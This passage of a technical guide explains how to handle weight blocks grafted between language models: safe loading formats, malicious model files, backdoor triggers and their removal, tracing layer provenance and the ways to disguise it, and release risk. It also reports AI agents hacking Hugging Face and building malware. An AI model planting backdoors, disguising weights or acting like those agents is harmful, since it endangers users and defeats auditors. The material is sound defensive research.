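If a file needs a function that isn't on the approved list, loading stops with an error message. According to the message, setting `weights_only=False` will probably get the file to load but can run arbitrary code. That makes the setting unsafe for a stranger's file, and a plain block of weights shouldn't need it.

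Weights-only loading has also had security flaws. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch framework* describes one that let malicious files run code in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another that could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed the second flaw in version 2.10.0, so recipients should use that version or later.

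### Safetensors and the files around it

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share weights without the risk of running someone else's code, according to its post *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A safetensors file contains no instructions. It starts with a table of each weight matrix's name, shape and position, followed by the weights. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, rates safetensors as the safest choice and recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment.

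A recipient should ask the maker for a safetensors file. If only a `.pt` file exists, the recipient can convert it on a machine with no stored passwords or network access and use only the converted copy. Conversion keeps the weights the same, so any backdoor in them survives.

The other files in a download need checking too. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so it is best to load the safetensors file by its exact name. A configuration file can also direct the loading software to Python scripts in the same folder. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a November 2026 case in which, if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, such scripts ran before the software read any weights and stole passwords. A block of standard layers needs no scripts from its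 maker, so a recipient can leave that setting off.

### How common malicious files are

Pickle files are still fairly common. *DITTO* (2026) found them in 929 (9.3 percent) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of these files. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 21 "unsafe" and 2,998, about a third, "caution", which means recipients must decide for themselves whether to trust those files.

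Counts of dangerous models vary widely with what the scanner looks for. The security company Protect AI reported in *4M Models Scanned* that, by April 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Many of these issues may be harmless. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers.

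A single malicious repository can reach many people. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The copy included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The number of victims is unknown because downloading the files did no harm unless someone ran the script.

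### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one number in the weights gives a completely different code, so a recipient can check for changes by comparing the download's hash with the one the maker published. The maker can also sign the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
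|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that someone hashed | Who made the file and whether it was safe to begin with |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed this exact file | Whether that person is honest, and whether someone stole the key |
| Malware scan | The scanner found nothing it recognises as harmful | New kinds of malware, and backdoors in the weights |
| Safetensors format | The weights file contains no code to run | Scripts beside the weights, and backdoors in the weights |

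A hash published next to the file gives little protection against an attacker who controls the page, because the attacker can replace both. Websites can also be broken into, as when AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). It is safer to get the hash or public key from somewhere else, such as the maker's own website.

Two of the models that Düzgün found show that a hash can reveal a change to a file but not whether the original was safe. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the models' files already contained hidden malware when an update on 26 November added the text needed to activate it. Anyone who had saved the hash of an earlier copy would have noticed the update, but that copy also contained the malware.

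A mismatch doesn't always mean an attack. HackerNoon's *The Wild West of Hugging Face* reports 16 mismatches in a sample of 2,500 models and attributes them to corrupted files. Whatever the cause, the recipient should delete the file and download it again. Repair training changes the weights, so for a graft it makes sense to keep one hash for the block as received and another for the finished model.

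### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

A backdoor stays inactive until the input contains its *trigger*, such as a particular phrase. Researchers measure how reliably the trigger works by planting a backdoor themselves, adding the trigger to test inputs with a different correct answer, and calculating the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}$$

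Tong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, trained models to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A model with a backdoor got 96.0 percent of ordinary sentences right, and a clean model got 95.9 percent. But when the researchers added the trigger, a rare word, to positive sentences, the backdoored model called all of them negative, while the clean model called 4.1 percent negative.

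An ordinary benchmark is unlikely to contain the trigger at all. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the chance that a benchmark of 10,000 questions includes it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Even if a test input happened to contain the trigger, the backdoor would probably cause only one wrong answer, which nobody would notice. A recipient who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure the attack success rate, so a block that passes every available test may still contain a backdoor.

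An attack success rate is also meaningful only when compared with the rate for a clean model, which can give the attacker's answer by mistake. On a test of offensive language, Tong and colleagues' clean model gave that answer to between 29.0 and 53.6 percent of triggered inputs, depending on the kind of trigger.

### Testing the combined model

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that components that seem harmless separately can form an unsafe model when merged. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* reports that an attacker who controls only some layers during training can plant behaviour in the whole model.

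The recipient therefore has to search both the parts and the finished graft for backdoors, and should repeat the search after repair training, averaging or adding an adapter. Wang and colleagues merged models rather than copying blocks of layers, so it is unknown how easily the same thing could happen in a graft.

A useful test is to run the grafted model and the original host on the same prompts and look for conditions under which their outputs differ sharply. The prompts should resemble real use, with the same system instructions, languages, document formats and tool outputs. The test may reveal a backdoor with a common trigger, but probably not one that depends on a rare phrase.

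### Guided Module Substitution

Tong and colleagues developed Guided Module Substitution, a way to remove a backdoor without retraining the model. It replaces some of the suspect model's weight matrices with those of a second model, which must have the same architecture and have been trained on a similar task. In the film review experiment, the second model had been trained on longer reviews from IMDB.

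The largest model in the main experiments, RoBERTa-large, has 24 layers with six matrices each, or 144 in total. There are $2^{144}$ ways to choose which of them to replace, far too many to test, so the method searches step by step:

1. Replace all 144 matrices with those of the second model. This should remove the backdoor, but also much of what the suspect model learned.
2. Try giving back one layer at a time, or one type of matrix across all the selected layers.
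3. Score each option by how much it lowers the estimated ASR and how much accuracy it costs. With a weight $w$ that sets the importance of accuracy, the score is in essence

$$\text{score} = (\text{fall in ASR}) - w \times (\text{loss of accuracy})$$

4. Keep the best option and repeat. Stop when further steps no longer improve the score, and return the best combination found.

The search tests fewer than 500 combinations and took four minutes on one GPU. It estimates the two parts of the score using examples from the suspect model's training data. It uses a random sample in place of clean data, and the examples on which the model is most confident in place of poisoned data, because models with backdoors tend to be unusually confident about poisoned examples.

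The table shows the film review results for four kinds of trigger, in percent.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | ASR of a clean model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 96.0 | 91.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Choice of synonyms | 98.0 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 95.4 | 91.7 |
| Sentence structure | 96.5 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 |

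The method brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to about the level of a clean model or below. Averaging the two models worked far worse, leaving the ASR between 56.2 and 84.4 percent. Filtering the training data and retraining stopped the first two triggers with almost no loss of accuracy, but left the ASR for the synonym trigger at 97.3 percent.

The substitution lowered accuracy by about four points. The IMDB model scored 89.1 percent and had no backdoor, so combining the models gained only two to three points over using this second model alone. The benefit was much greater on a test of sorting news articles. The second model alone scored 70.2 percent, while the combined models scored at least 90.4 percent with an attack success rate of 6.5 percent or less.

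Tong and colleagues also tested their method on Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with about 7 billion weights. It reduced the attack success rate from at least 95.9 percent to between 3.5 and 16.4 percent, while accuracy mostly fell by two to six points. These models only classified film reviews, and the method replaced parts of LoRA adapters, not the models' own layers. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a grafted block in a chatbot.

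If the suspect model turns out to be clean, the method does little harm. Accuracy on film reviews went from 95.9 to 95.8 percent.

### Where substitution fails

The method fails if the second model has the same backdoor with the same trigger. In a test of this case, the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent. The method still worked when the second model had a different backdoor, so the recipient mainly needs a second model from an unrelated source, which is unlikely to share the trigger. The two models also need to share the same base model, or their matrices may not be compatible.

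The search can also fail if too much of the supposedly clean sample is poisoned. On news articles, the ASR was 1.4 percent when 70 percent of that sample was poisoned, but 99.8 percent when 80 percent was. Such a large share is unlikely in practice, and a low share of poison in the training data may be a more realistic problem. When 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, instead of the 20 percent used in the main experiments, the method left an ASR of 12.4 percent for the rare-word trigger, up from 4.5 percent.

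The need for training data is a bigger obstacle for someone who receives a block without any. Tong and colleagues tried the method with only clean examples, which a recipient might be able to find publicly. The attack success rate still fell to 4.7 percent, but accuracy dropped to 88.3 percent, slightly below the second model's accuracy on its own, so the recipient might as well use the second model.

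Reusing a known list of replacements might help. When Tong and colleagues applied the list found for the rare-word trigger to the other three film review models, the attack success rate fell to between 9.8 and 22.3 percent and accuracy stayed above 90 percent. But someone has to make the list first, using data for the same task.

Later training can bring some of the backdoor back. After fine-tuning on data that included 0.1 percent of the original poisoned examples, the repaired model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 3.8 to 11.9 percent. A clean model's ASR rose to 9.5 percent with the same training, so most of the increase probably came from learning the backdoor anew. A recipient should use only trusted text for any repair training.

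### Subtracting a known backdoor

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, propose a defence that needs neither the attacker's data nor the trigger. The defender trains two copies of a model on the same task, one clean and one with a simple, known backdoor. For the image models in the study, the known trigger was a white square. The difference between their weights is a *backdoor vector*, and the defender subtracts a multiple of it from the merged model:

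$$V = \theta_{\text{backdoor}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda V$$

This can work against an unknown backdoor only if that backdoor changes the weights in a similar way to the known one. Pawlak and colleagues found this similarity between some attacks. They tested the defence on models merged from ten image classifiers, one of which had a backdoor. The table gives results in percent for $\lambda = 0.5$.

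| Attack | Image set | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 11.1 | 89.7 | 89.1 |
| Existing attack | ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 50.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Stronger attack | CIFAR100 | 79.7 | 47.1 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Stronger attack | ImageNet100 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 |

The defence lowers accuracy by less than one point, but often leaves the backdoor working. The backdoor still succeeds on about half of the triggered images in the second row, and on nearly all of them in the last row. Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline, not a final solution. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they can only use the drop in accuracy to choose $\lambda$.

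These results may not hold for copied layers. Merging ten models heavily dilutes the weight changes from each, which reduced the attack success rate of one simple backdoor to 0.3 percent or less without any defence. A copied block keeps its weights at full strength, so a backdoor that disappears in an average could survive in a graft, though one that depends on layers outside the block might stop working. Pawlak and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and the method's effect on language models is unknown.

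Some of the attacks studied also exploit weaknesses that the base model had before fine-tuning. A host built from the same base could have those weaknesses too, and replacing the donor block would not remove them.

If a recipient suspects a block and still has the original host, going back to that host is safer than using either defence, but the recipient loses the new skill.

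## Tracing where a model's layers came from

When someone finds a backdoor or stolen data in a published model, everyone who has copied layers from it needs to know. Labels are a poor guide to a model's origins. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face named no parent, and the site doesn't check the parents that the others name. An auditor can often recover part of a model's history from its weights, and sometimes from its outputs alone. Grafts are hard to trace because the donor and host models are usually closely related.

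### Hashing every weight matrix

The test that takes the least compute is to hash each weight tensor and look up the result in a list of hashes from known models. Llama 2 7B has 291 weight tensors, nine in each of its 32 layers and three outside them. If 72 of a model's hashes match layers 15–22 of a reasoning model and the rest match an instruction-tuned one, the auditor has found the graft, its position and both source models.

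The hash should cover only the weights' values and arrangement, so that a layer still matches after it is renumbered. Storing the same values in a wider number format changes the bytes, so it makes sense to convert all weights to 32-bit numbers before hashing. Matches between weights that are all ones or all zeros are not evidence of copying, because many models start with such values.

Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that any further training or rounding breaks a hash match. Hashing would find every copied layer in the grafts by Lee and colleagues, who did no training afterwards, but it would miss a block that went through repair training. The host's frozen layers would still match, so the unmatched layers would show where the block is.

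### Testing for separate random starts

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that still works after a great deal of further training. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent. This is true if each model started from its own random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other.

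The test uses the units inside the feed-forward part. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of them per layer, in an arbitrary order. If two models started separately, unit 1 in one has no reason to resemble unit 1 in the other. If they started from the same weights, training usually leaves each unit in its place. The test has five steps:

1. Take the same feed-forward matrix from the same layer of both models. Each row belongs to one unit.
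2. Measure the cosine similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and let $\pi(i)$ be the partner of unit $i$.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the units' positions and those of their partners, where $h$ is the number of units:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

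4. Convert $r$ into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent.
5. Combine the p-values $p_1, \dots, p_L$ of all $L$ layers by Fisher's method. If the models are independent, the following sum has a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom:

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

Suppose a layer had only four units, with partners 2, 1, 4 and 3. Each partner is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $r = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. This could easily be luck with four units, but with 11,008, chance rarely moves $r$ more than 0.02 from zero, and a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value below one in ten million.

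Fisher's method lets weak evidence add up. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.2, the combined p-value would be about 0.0015.

The p-values are exact as long as the training of one of the two models treated all units alike, as standard training methods do. A developer can therefore test a stranger's model without trusting the stranger's account of its training.

### Results on models with known histories

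Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 pairs that share an ancestor, with p-values too small for the software to represent (below about $10^{-308}$). One of these models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

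Zhu and colleagues tested whether two models could look related just because they had the same training. They trained two OLMo models with 7 billion weights on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and ran four tests at each of four checkpoints. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, and a value that low would turn up by chance about a third of the time in 16 independent tests. There was no sign of a growing resemblance, though the last checkpoint came after 18 billion tokens, which is early in the training of such a model.

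Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version for feed-forward parts that compute

$$D\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ux)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each unit multiplies one output of the matrix $G$ by one output of $U$, so anyone who shuffles the rows of $G$ has to shuffle the rows of $U$ in the same way. The second version pairs the units once by their $G$ outputs and once by their $U$ outputs, then measures whether the two pairings agree, which they do for related models however the rows were shuffled.

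This version's result isn't guaranteed to be a true p-value, though it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs. The test also still detected the shared origin when Zhu and colleagues replaced a feed-forward part of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with one twice as wide that they had trained from scratch to imitate the original. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the weakest result was about $10^{-26}$.

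### Comparing every layer with every other layer

A grafted block may sit at a different depth from the one it came from, so the auditor has to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. For two 32-layer models, this takes $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, two unrelated models would produce about 51 false matches. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons keeps the chance of even one false match at or below 5 percent:

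$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}024} \approx 0.00005$$

This stricter threshold costs little, because true matches usually have far smaller values.

Zhu and colleagues used the second version of their test to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had made by cutting down the larger model. Each of the smaller model's 28 layers matched a layer of the larger one, in the same order. The 11th, 17th, 23rd and 29th of the larger model's 32 layers had no match. The test found these matches even though Meta had also reduced the hidden dimension from 4,096 to 3,072 and the number of feed-forward units from 14,336 to 8,192.

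The result for Llama 3.2 1B was less complete. The test found sources for all 16 layers except the 12th, 13th and 14th. The matches before this gap are three layers apart in the larger model, so the missing sources are probably its 24th, 27th and 30th layers. A layer without a match may still be a copy that has changed too much for the test to detect.

The auditor may also need to test single matrices. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a model of mixed design that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues applied the basic test separately to the embeddings and to each matrix in the first layer:

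| Part | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | $1.6 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Attention: query | $6.2 \times 10^{-190}$ |
| Attention: key | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Attention: value | $1.6 \times 10^{-114}$ |
| Attention: output | 0.010 |
| Feed-forward: $G$ | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward: $U$ | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward: $D$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-80}$ |

With eight tests, the threshold is $0.05/8 \approx 0.006$. Five parts pass it, and the attention output narrowly misses. $G$ and $U$ show no sign of a shared origin, so an auditor who followed the standard procedure and tested only $U$ would have missed the connection in this layer.

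The same grid of comparisons would reveal duplicated layers. In SOLAR, for example, layers 8–23 of the original model should each match twice.

### When every layer is related

Most grafts join models of the same lineage, because their layers already fit together. If a builder puts layers from a reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model with the same base, the independence test will show that every layer of the result is related to both models. Zhu and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish a shared ancestor from direct descent, so the auditor has to determine which of the two models each layer is closest to.

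The following invented example shows how to do this. Each distance is the size of the difference between two versions of a layer's weights, as a percentage of the size of the weights.

| Layer | Suspect to host | Suspect to donor | Host to donor | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Host, unchanged |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Host, with a little more training |
| 12 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Donor, with a little more training |
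| 13 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 | Donor, with a little more training |
| 14 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | An equal blend of both |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Unclear |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Neither version as it stands |

Layers 12 and 13 came from the donor, and the small changes in layers 11–13 are consistent with a round of repair training. Layer 15 can't be traced to either the host or the donor, because the two hardly differ there and the later training changed the layer by more than that difference.

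Layers 14 and 16 are each as far from one sibling, the host, as from the other, the donor. Layer 14's two distances add up to the distance between host and donor, so it lies on a straight line between them, as an average would. Layer 16 lies well off the corresponding line. It may come from a third sibling, or someone may have trained it heavily.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) makes a similar comparison on real models, checking each of the 602 weight matrices in a merged robot-control model against those of its two sources, a vision-language model and a version of that model trained to control robots. The merged model was closer to the robot version throughout. In a graft of whole layers, the closer source should instead change abruptly at the edges of the grafted block.

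A single similarity score for the whole model is much less useful. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 between a merged model's weights and those of its three parents. Nearly all of each score comes from the base weights that the models share, so the small differences between them barely affect it.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, deals with this by subtracting the base model first. Let $y$ be a sample of the suspect's weights, $x_0$ the weights at the same positions in the base model, and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ those in the candidate parents. The tool finds the shares $\beta_i$ that best fit

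$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i (x_i - x_0)$$

Each difference $x_i - x_0$ is what candidate $i$ learned after branching from the base. These differences are usually nearly orthogonal, so the fit can separate them. If a layer was copied unchanged from the donor, the donor's share should be 1 and every other share 0.

The tool samples the same positions in every model, so it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion weights instead of about 15 GB. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on merges whose makers had published their recipes. One merge blends two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that change from layer to layer. For the attention parts, the recovered proportions correlated at 0.999 with the published ones and differed from them by at most 0.048. The feed-forward estimates were poor only in layer 0, where the two parents are almost identical, as in layer 15 of the example.

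None of the published test cases is a graft of whole layers, and the tool's overall result could be wrong for such a graft. The tool reports a merge only if a mixture removes at least 30 percent of the error that the best single parent leaves. Suppose a donor block replaces 8 of 32 layers, and the host and donor differ by the same amount in every layer. The best fixed mixture for the whole model is then a quarter donor and three quarters host. This mixture removes only 25 percent of the squared error, so the tool would not report a merge. The donor's share of each layer should still show the graft, by jumping from 0 to 1 and back.

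The tool also rejects merges that change the number of layers, including insertions. It found no match for SOLAR and reported the difference in depth as the reason. An auditor could first use Zhu and colleagues' grid to work out which layers correspond, then measure the distances by hand.

Thakur and Khoury tested grafts between unrelated models by copying 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 layers from one small network into another that had started separately. For each layer, their method multiplies the two feed-forward matrices, which cancels any shuffling of the units. It then removes a component that all trained networks have in common, compares what is left, and averages the results over the layers to give a similarity score. The score rose with the number of copied layers, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Plain cosine similarity between the weights did slightly better, at 0.98, so the new score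 has an advantage only when someone has disguised the weights.

The score measures how much two models share, but it doesn't show which layers they share or which model came first. It can also vary widely among closely related models. Compared with Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored 0.995, while CodeLlama, which had much more training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models scored 0.0004 or less.

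Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the hidden state would defeat their score, but argue that the learned scaling factors in common models make such a rotation impossible without changing the outputs. This is wrong, because anyone can fold those factors into the neighbouring matrices, as Li and Shen do. Zhu and colleagues rotated Llama 2 in a similar way. The second version of their test still recognised the rotated model, but the basic test missed it, with a p-value of 0.52.

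*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also treats the model as a whole, and finds that a merged model stays recognisably similar to all three of its parents under several kinds of fingerprint. For mixture-of-experts models, *RouteMark* (2025) notes that whole-model methods detect reuse but can't identify which expert was reused, so it uses the router's behaviour to identify the expert.

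A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. For comparison, unrelated pairs typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Tests that use only a model's outputs

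Many companies offer a model as an online service without releasing its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test such models by sending the same random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and unrelated control models. They count how often the next token from the possible parent and from each control matches the suspect's. If the possible parent matches significantly more often than every control, they conclude that the suspect derives from it.

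If the parent agrees on 60 percent of 3,000 prompts and the best control on 55 percent, the difference is about 3.9 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the links they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 percent of all real links. Using more prompts found more of the real links but also raised the share of reported links that were false, because the test began to pick up similarities that came only from similar training. When the test used only four controls, picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the reported links were real.

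In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the order of the training data instead. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. The tester takes passages from the original model's training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the original model's training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independently trained model should show no correlation, even if it learned from the same text.

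The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. With a million passages, the standard error is about 0.001. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and in all but six cases the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$.

| | Agreement with controls | Training order |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from the suspect | Its next token for each prompt | Token probabilities, or an estimate of them from its answers |
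| Other requirements | The possible parent and suitable controls | The parent's training data, in order |
| Risk of a false link | Higher if the controls are poorly chosen | Known exactly, if the developer shuffled the data |
| Who can run it | Anyone who can query the models | The developer, or anyone if the ordered data are public |

Neither method was designed for grafted models. Each gives one result for the whole model, so it can't locate a grafted block. If the host and donor derive from the same base model, both will resemble the suspect model and carry traces of the base's training order.

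The donor's maker could run the test on the order of the donor's own fine-tuning data, but the test is weak on a small dataset. With 1,000 passages, as in Al-Zuraiqi's experiments, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.03, larger than many of the correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues found. An auditor who has the weights should therefore start with them.

### Data, distillation and unpublished donors

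A match between layers shows where the weights came from, but not which data they were trained on. The training-order test can check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, but only if the tester already has the data and knows its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that one Pythia model, labelled as trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, was trained on the version with duplicates. *WARP* (2026) has the more ambitious aim of recovering the mix of training data from the weights.

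A distilled model inherits no weights that could be traced to its teacher. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, students trained from scratch to imitate a model scored 0.002 on average against their teacher, and unrelated models scored 0.003. A test of outputs might detect some resemblance, but couldn't easily distinguish imitation from similar training data. Imitation of a single part may be easier to detect, since Zhu and colleagues still recognised the feed-forward parts they had trained to imitate the originals.

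An unpublished donor is the hardest to trace, because every method here compares the model under investigation with known models. A fit to the wrong candidates can still look informative. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list of candidates, their tool gave one of the model's grandparents a share of 0.44, though it correctly did not classify the model as a merge.

In the distance example, layer 16 could be a copy from an unpublished sibling or the host's own layer after heavy training. In either case, the layer would be related to the base but far from every known version. The auditor can't tell which from the weights alone and would need the maker's training records or the missing donor.

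## Deciding whether to release a block or a grafted model

Nobody can recall published weights, so a maker has to think about misuse before releasing a block. A block adds to the danger only if it lets people do something harmful that they couldn't already do with the models available to them. Whether it does depends on who else has the donor model and what the host model can already do.

### What a block adds for someone who wants to misuse it

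If the donor is public, releasing a block copied from it usually adds little risk, because anyone who wants the donor's abilities can download the whole model. The whole model normally works better than a few of its layers, as the Llama donor did in the mathematics grafts by Lee and colleagues. Releasing the block might still add risk if it gave a dangerous skill to a host that is much more capable than the donor in other ways.

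If the donor is private, the block may be the only way for outsiders to get the skill. Holding back the rest of the donor is weak protection, because recipients can try the block in any public host and train the result further. The maker should therefore test for dangerous abilities in the strongest compatible hosts available to recipients, as well as in the donor.

The hardest case is a host whose developer deliberately left out a dangerous capability. A block from another model might bring it back.

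### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns dangerous facts is safer to publish. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed documents related to biological weapons from the data for the others.

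A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The strong filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage, so it removed only 4.96 percent there. The classifier used less than one percent as much compute as training.

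O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

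The filtered models also resisted O'Brien and colleagues' attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times more than safeguards added to a finished model withstood. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but did not change the filtered models' scores.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training. The models were also fairly weak, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. More capable models might relearn the missing knowledge faster.

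### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Several later projects instead collect it in a separate part of the network, which the developer can remove from the public version and keep for approved users.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some attention heads and feed-forward units for the unwanted topic. Text on that topic updates only the reserved weights, and the model trains on other subjects with those weights set to zero. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently. The team tested this on a model with 254 million weights, with Wikipedia's biology articles as the unwanted topic. Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's hidden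 states for the unwanted topic. Training was about 6 percent less efficient on general knowledge, but the method was more robust than filtering to wrongly labelled documents.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small feed-forward module to each layer for every restricted topic, so one training run can produce many versions of a model. They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a topic's modules had about the same effect as never training on that topic, both in this model and in a series of models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. However, their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would resist a determined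 attacker.

Both methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a finished mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the developer copies the eight experts that dangerous texts activate most compared with ordinary texts. Further training on dangerous texts updates only the copies, while the original experts learn to handle ordinary text without them. The developer then removes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remains.

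The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent. The last two columns show the scores after another 250 million tokens of ordinary training.

| Model | Original | Experts removed | Experts put back | Experts removed, after more training | RMU alone, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 80.8 | 42.8 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 61.9 | 55.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 71.0 | 41.3 | 60.8 |

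The removal was fairly precise. Qwen3.5 fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent on MMLU, a general exam, and across the three models more than half of the MMLU losses were in biology and health subjects.

The comparison in the last two columns is not entirely fair, because Jin and colleagues trained their model with the dangerous experts in place and removed them afterwards, so the experts could absorb relevant updates. An outsider who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so any new knowledge would go into the remaining weights. The figures are therefore good evidence that a developer can keep improving such a model before release, but not that the public version would resist retraining by someone else.

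### Whether a block from an unfiltered sibling would undo these measures

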